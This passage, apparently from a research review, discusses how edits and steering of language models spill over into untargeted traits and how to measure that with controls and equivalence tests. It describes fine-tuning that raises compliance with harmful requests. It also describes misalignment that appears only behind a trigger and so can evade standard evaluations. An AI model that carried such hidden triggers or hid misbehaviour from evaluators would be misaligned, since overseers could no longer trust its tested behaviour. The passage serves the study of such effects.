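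The judge has to stay the same too. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel if they affect the answers before and after the edit equally. They may not cancel if the edit changes the style of the answers. A judge that scores blunt answers as disrespectful would give lower scores for respect after an edit that only removed flattery.

### Choosing contexts in advance

A researcher who looks at the results and then selects the contexts with the largest changes will exaggerate the spillover, because measurement error probably inflated those changes. She should choose the contexts, their weights and the main comparison before the edit, ideally from records of how people use the model. To explore further, she can search many contexts and then test the interesting ones with new questions.

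In a preliminary test, Kaplan measured seven dimensions of behaviour, then kept the two with the clearest changes and wrote new questions for them. Self-interest scores, which were higher when the model declined unneeded resources, fell by about 18 points in the preliminary test and 12 with the new questions. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so chance could explain the difference, but one would expect some shrinkage after selecting the largest results.

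A small pilot can also show where extra queries would help most. Messing recommends varying the factors that differ in actual use and estimating how much each contributes.

### Control edits

Even a well-measured change may have little to do with the content of an edit, since training a model on almost anything can alter its behaviour. Hunter, Terry and Cohen (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, observed characteristic changes that did not depend on the trait they targeted. A *control edit* estimates this general effect. The researcher trains another copy of the original model on neutral data, with the same number of examples and the same settings, and calculates:

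effect of the edit's content in context c = mean after edit − mean after control edit

Suppose that a control edit also raises respect for users' decisions in medical advice, by 10 points, but has no effect in financial advice. The developer could attribute only 2 points of the medical increase to the training against flattery, but all 12 points of the financial decrease. With a standard error of 2, the remaining medical effect would no longer be significant. Users would still get medical advice from a model that scores 12 points higher, so she should report both comparisons.

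Kaplan used this kind of control when training two small models on medical advice that was either correct or subtly harmful, with the same questions in both sets. Training on the correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they show how easily a researcher without a control could blame harmful data for a side effect of training.

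Neutral data can be hard to find. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on behaviour appropriate in one context can make a model behave badly in another. A control edit therefore needs the same tests in the same contexts as the real edit. For an edit to activations, the control can be a random direction of equal strength. *VERS* (2026) added such a direction at the same points in the model's answers as the real edit.

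A single edited copy supports a claim only about that copy. To make a claim about the method, the researcher has to repeat the edit with different random seeds, which are the starting numbers that determine chance events in training. The seeds add another source of variation, and she should repeat the control edit in the same way.

### Claiming that an edit had no effect

A change that is not statistically significant may still be large, especially in a small study. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence that two models are equivalent. To claim that an edit had no meaningful effect, the researcher chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest change she would ignore. She then runs two tests, one of whether the effect is below the upper margin and one of whether it is above the lower margin. Both tests succeed at the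 5% level if the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

In the office emails, the measured effect is 0 with a standard error of 2.0, so the interval runs from −3.3 to +3.3. The developer can claim equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. If paired prompts reduced the standard error to 1.1, the interval would be ±1.8 and she could claim equivalence within 3 points.

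The noise view supports only a weak conclusion about the average. With four contexts and a standard error of 4.9 points, the 90% interval is roughly ±11.5 points. The developer has not detected an average spillover, but she cannot rule out a fairly large one across the wider set of contexts she wants to describe.

The margin should reflect what matters in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. Some studies instead calculate the narrowest margin their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats that margin only as a bound on how large the effect could be, since a noisy enough study could pass with a very wide margin.

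Claiming that an edit had no effect in any tested context requires applying the margin to each context separately, because the drop of 40 points in 1% of prompts would easily pass a 1-point margin for the average. The claim about every context needs no correction for multiple tests, since all contexts have to pass and each additional one makes the claim harder to support.

The measured effect of an edit covers only the conditions tested. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, yet Qwen's self-interest scores stayed within 3 points of the control model's when Qwen reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points below the control.

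## What experiments on edited and steered models show

Edits usually change more than the trait they target. Some of these side effects recur across models, and some appear regardless of which trait the researchers meant to change. Most experiments measured side effects in a single copy of each edited model, and few compared the effects of the same edit across contexts.

### Spillover among 24 traits

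Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time, including cooperation, narcissism and care for the user, and measured what happened to the other 23. They used four methods:

- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait;
- eight example answers placed in the prompt;
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a judge scored high on the trait.

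The first two methods change the context. Only the last two change a model's weights and count as edits. The models were Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, its base version without post-training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They answered at least 100 test questions per trait in free text, and GPT-5.6-luna scored each answer from 0 to 100.

The spillover from trait A to trait B is:

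S(A→B) = z_B(after raising A) − z_B(before)

z_B = (1/σ_B) · average over questions of log( (s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s) )

Here s is the judge's score, and σ_B is the standard deviation of trait B's transformed scores across answers. A spillover of 1 means that trait B's average transformed score shifted by one standard deviation of individual answers. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 85 to 95 counts nearly three times as much as a rise from 50 to 60.

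Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because the targeted trait had barely changed. In the rest, the average change in untargeted traits, ignoring direction, was about a quarter of the change in the targeted trait (median ratio 0.27). The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model.

Noise inflates this ratio because random changes count as spillover whichever direction they go. With about 150 questions per trait, sampling noise alone could produce an average change of roughly 0.09. This has little effect on the ratio for a strong edit. If an edit raises its own trait by 1, noise would turn a true average spillover of 0.25 into a measured 0.27. But if an edit raises its own trait by only 0.3, a ratio of 0.27 means an average change of 0.08 in the other traits, which noise alone could produce.

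### Why agreement between models matters

With fine-tuning, the spillover measured in one model predicted the spillover in others, so it was not pure noise. Spillover in one model correlated at 0.71 with the prediction from the other models, and the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69.

The second figure also puts an upper limit on the noise. When the errors in two sets of measurements are independent, the sets cannot correlate more highly than their typical reliability. At least about 69% of the variance in measured spillover is therefore repeatable, leaving at most about 31% as noise. This noise includes random variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model separately.

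Repeatable changes may still not be changes in values. The three models shared their training examples, test questions and judge, so an odd question could have affected all three in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, and fine-tuning may have moved the models towards Claude's general character. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from other models. Its traits shifted towards those of Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.71) when it was trained on their answers, but there was no clear effect for Nemotron.

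Shared example answers cannot explain all of the agreement between models. Reinforcement learning used no example answers, and its spillover still correlated at 0.63 between models. For system prompts, the correlation was 0.83.

The method also affected which other traits changed. Fine-tuning spillover correlated at 0.58 with spillover from system prompts in the same model, and at 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning. The first figure fits the persona selection model, in which instructions and edits could both bring out a character with its own set of traits. But Hunter and colleagues point out that this model does not explain why the methods differ. The sets of traits also did not closely match those found in people. Correlations between human traits predicted fine-tuning spillover at only 0.32, and training for cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards the user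 and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

### Drift

Fine-tuning changed some traits in the same direction almost regardless of its target. Hunter and colleagues call this *drift* and estimate it by averaging:

drift in trait B = average of S(A→B) over all other targeted traits A

Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99). An edit's effects on traits it did not target correlated at 0.58 with the average effects of the other edits, so much of this spillover had little to do with which trait was targeted.

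Qwen's drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between Qwen and its base version. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the post-training that made the model a helpful assistant.

As a control, the researchers also trained three copies of each model on neutral examples, which targeted no particular trait. Qwen moved in the same directions but less far, by +0.15, +0.15 and −0.34 on the three traits above. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether an edit appears to have an effect of its own. If an edit lowers Qwen's care for the user by 1, its specific effect is almost zero relative to drift but −0.66 relative to neutral training. Neutral training better shows what fine-tuning does in general, because drift also includes anything that the example answers for the 24 traits have in common, such as a more opinionated style.

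### Luck in training

Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run. The three neutral copies are the closest to repeats, but each used a different dataset. Agreement between models supports the overall pattern more strongly than it supports any single number. Findings that appeared in all three models, such as the effect of cooperation training on harmful requests (+0.84 on average), are more secure.

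*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) directly estimates variation between runs. The researchers fine-tuned models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Harmfulness rose every time, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, copies of a small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82.

Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04 between copies. The difference between one edited copy and one control copy would then have a standard deviation of about 0.055, and the noise floor would be about 0.11. Asking more questions would not lower that floor. Copies of larger models may vary less, but a study with a single copy cannot show that.

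Hunter and colleagues did not measure spillover under different personas or tasks either. They averaged each trait's score over test questions covering many scenarios, so opposite changes in different scenarios could cancel out.

### Steering towards one value and its rival

Edits with different targets can also share much of their effect on a model's activations. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base for 24 traits and recorded the direction each edit moved the activations. A component common to all the edits made up about half the length of each direction. Even edits for opposing traits moved the activations in partly similar directions.

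In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one steering vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations under an instruction to apply the framework and under a neutral instruction. A judge scored each answer to a moral dilemma on its use of each framework, from 0 to 1.

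Plain instructions to apply Kantian or utilitarian ethics raised the requested framework's score relative to its rival's by between three quarters of a point and one point. But in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors produced scores within a few hundredths of each other, and sometimes exactly the same answer. These vectors were fairly weak, so small differences are unsurprising, but at a much higher strength both still moved the two scores in the same direction. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished one framework from the other, and the rest mostly represented a request to apply some ethical framework.

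Steering a model towards utilitarianism affects its Kantian reasoning about as much, so a developer who measured only utilitarian reasoning might wrongly think the edit had worked. Comparing her steering vector with a random one would not reveal the problem, because a random vector contains no request for ethical reasoning. Xu and Sun recommend comparing the steering vector with one built in the same way for a rival target. The problem doesn't affect every pair of targets, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved answers in different directions.

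### How steering fades in conversation

A steering effect can also change within a single conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had one model play an assistant and another a user who pushed the assistant towards a particular value. They wrote five scenarios that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models, and each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers tested four steering methods and seven combinations of pressure in 570 configurations, each repeated with five random seeds.

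The researchers trained a probe to read the two competing values from the assistant's activations after each turn. At turn t, the assistant's relative alignment is:

A_t = standardised score for one value − standardised score for its rival

*Net drift* is A₁₀ − A₁, the change from the first turn to the last. It is unrelated to the drift between edits that Hunter and colleagues measured.

Without any steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the steering and the user pushed an assistant in opposite directions, the side pushing towards the model's own preference won on average in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether that side was the steering or the user.

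An average over ten turns can hide a brief effect. In one condition, a system prompt favoured self-direction while the user argued for security, and all three models favoured self-direction on average. But Qwen's alignment with self-direction started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The larger Llama's score fell gradually from 1.13 to 0.40. Only the smaller Llama's score was stable, staying between 0.55 and 0.83.

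Some of this decline would have happened without steering. With the same user, Qwen's net drift was −1.18 without steering and −1.96 with it, so the effect of steering shrank by 0.78. The effect shrank by 0.76 in the larger Llama and grew by 0.20 in the smaller one.

In other conditions, the steering and the user both pushed against the model's preference. A positive number in this table means that the assistant moved back towards the value it originally favoured:

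| Model and target value | User only | System prompt | Prompt with reminders | Fixed vector | Adaptive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, power | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.13 | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Llama 8B, power | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Llama 70B, power | −0.24 | 0.94 | 0.56 | −0.44 | −0.12 |
| Qwen, security | −1.18 | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| Llama 8B, security | 0.09 | 1.25 | 1.04 | −0.48 | −0.37 |
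| Llama 70B, security | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

In the Llama models, the effect of system prompts clearly weakened over the conversation. When a system prompt steered the smaller Llama towards power, the probe reading had returned to universalism by the seventh turn. The effect of steering vectors lasted better, but they sometimes made the text hard to read. Under the fixed vector for security, the smaller Llama repeated itself and its coherence score fell from 93 to about 29 out of 100. A probe reading from such text is weak evidence of a lasting value. The larger Llama under the vector for power is a better example of persistence, because its coherence stayed at about 92.

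Liscio and colleagues conclude that Qwen did not revert in the security scenarios, but the advantage from steering still shrank by 1.09 over the conversation. Qwen moved towards security by only 0.09 with a system prompt, while it moved by 1.18 without steering (the "user only" column).

The probe measures what the activations represent, which could include the user's values as well as the assistant's. Liscio and colleagues did not check its measurements against human judgements of the conversations. Still, the changes across turns are large enough that testing only the first reply could give the wrong impression of a steering method.

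### Misalignment behind a trigger

The effect of fine-tuning can depend almost entirely on context. Hunter and colleagues cite a result by Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The models then gave misaligned answers on other subjects, but only with the trigger. An evaluator who averaged over ordinary prompts would find little or no effect and might attribute the rare bad answers to noise, even though the effect is consistently large when the trigger is present.

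A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted deliberately. In newer experiments, Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of preventing broad misalignment: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. With each method, a model could look safe under standard questions but still be misaligned when the prompt resembled the harmful training data.

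These triggers also vary in strength. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returns more strongly under prompts whose activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did. The behaviour seems to follow a conditional rule whose effect varies by degree. An evaluator could search for prompts whose activations resemble those of the training context, even if their wording looks unrelated.

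*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) addresses how far a behaviour learned in one context spreads to others. It proposes that this depends on how the persona that the training context brings out relates to the model's default persona. If so, the same examples could have a broad effect when paired with one system prompt and a narrow effect with another.

### Automated searches for side effects

Hunter and colleagues could find changes only in the 24 traits they had chosen. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead let a language model propose the differences:

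1. They group prompts on related subjects and collect answers to the same prompts from the original and edited models.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. A second language model receives the hypothesis and new answers, without knowing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
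4. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the models, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of hypotheses.

The third step uses new answers so that the method doesn't just confirm a quirk of the examples that suggested the hypothesis. To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly gave a model one of 36 personas through its prompt. In every run, at least one group of prompts about an unrelated trait led to a hypothesis that identified the persona. On average, 65% of such groups did.

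They then examined three edited models, all from early 2025 or before. One had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, one had ten edited facts, and one had undergone training to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed the test in three runs:

| Edit | Personality prompts (135 hypotheses) | Completions about people and other subjects (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
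|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The choice of prompts changed which edit seemed to have more side effects. On personality prompts, learning from reasoning produced over twice as many confirmed differences as the edited facts did, but on completions it produced fewer. Tests on personality prompts found no side effects from the third edit, but on completions that model left blanks or made factual errors slightly more often. Given one answer from each model, the second language model would have ranked them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

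The measured effect also depended on the answer format. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change after the ten factual edits. In free text, the edited model digressed into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics and endorsed dominance more often. The digressions probably came from the edited facts, one of which concerned Tirana.

A hypothesis that passes helps tell two models apart, but parts of it may be false. One that mentions both politics and a preference for dominance could pass even if only the part about politics is true. The comparison also has no control edit, so some of the differences may be general effects of changing a model's weights.

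### One effect size for many prompts

Pope and colleagues keep the results for each set of prompts separate. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) pooled results across sets of prompts in the robustness check of *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They changed the context with system prompts rather than editing the models, but an edit study could pool its results in the same way.

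Researchers compared prompts for high and low conscientiousness while varying the tone (such as poetic, academic or childlike), the order of the adjectives, the text after the question and the random sampling. They pooled the results from all variants and runs for each model and personality, and calculated one Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation) per benchmark.

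For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the paper's text calculates an effect size (d) of (0.846 − 0.700)/0.082 ≈ 1.78, but its table lists means of 0.862 and 0.822 and a d of 0.949. The difference in accuracy is either about 15 percentage points or 4, and it is unclear which is right.

Even a correct d would be hard to interpret, because more varied prompts would raise the standard deviation and lower d. Pooling the tones also hides any differences between them. A childlike tone, for instance, might lead the model to answer carelessly, so its result should stay separate.

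The personality prompts also changed the measurement noise. In Fitz and colleagues' table, the standard deviation of MMLU scores across prompt variations was 0.024 with low conscientiousness and 0.006 with high conscientiousness. This suggests that the low-conscientiousness personality was about four times as sensitive to prompt variation, although Fitz and colleagues describe their effects as robust to it.

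Fine-tuning could change a model's sensitivity to wording in the same way. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) therefore compares how rephrasing affects fine-tuned and untuned models before assessing whether fine-tuning has given a model a new personality.

### Edits tested in several contexts

A few studies test an edit in more than one context. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) told older Llama models to show one of three personality traits, then altered their activations to produce another. The edits could override the instruction, but some personality changes were much harder to produce than others, so the effect of an edit depended on the personality in the prompt. In *Persona Perspectives*, steering had different side effects under liberal and conservative personas.

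*More Than Just Style* (2026) compares personalities produced by training with those produced by a prompt, and also tests them under opposing instructions. Training four models to favour feeling over thinking raised the share of "feeling" answers in a questionnaire by 9 to 20 percentage points. Prompts raised it by 31 to 48 points in the three models with figures for both. The effect of such training could easily be weaker than the effect of context.

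*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison. The researchers gave moral questionnaires to original models, models trained on insecure code and control models trained on secure code, and had each play many personas. This let them examine whether harmful training changes only the default assistant or also how a model plays other characters.

Studies also need to train each edited model more than once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* uses five copies of each edited model, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports averages over three seeds. Few studies test the same edits across a planned set of contexts and also report how much the effect in each context varies between copies.

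Testing several contexts is not enough with a single copy, as this breakdown of one measured effect shows:

effect in context c for one copy = average effect + departure of context c + quirk of the copy + quirk of the copy in context c + measurement error

Asking more questions reduces only the last term. With only one edited copy, the researcher cannot separate the second term, which comes from the edit, from the fourth, which comes from chance. The developer who edited her model to reduce flattery precisely measured the opposite changes in medical and financial advice, but a second copy trained on the same data with a different seed might show a quite different split between the two.
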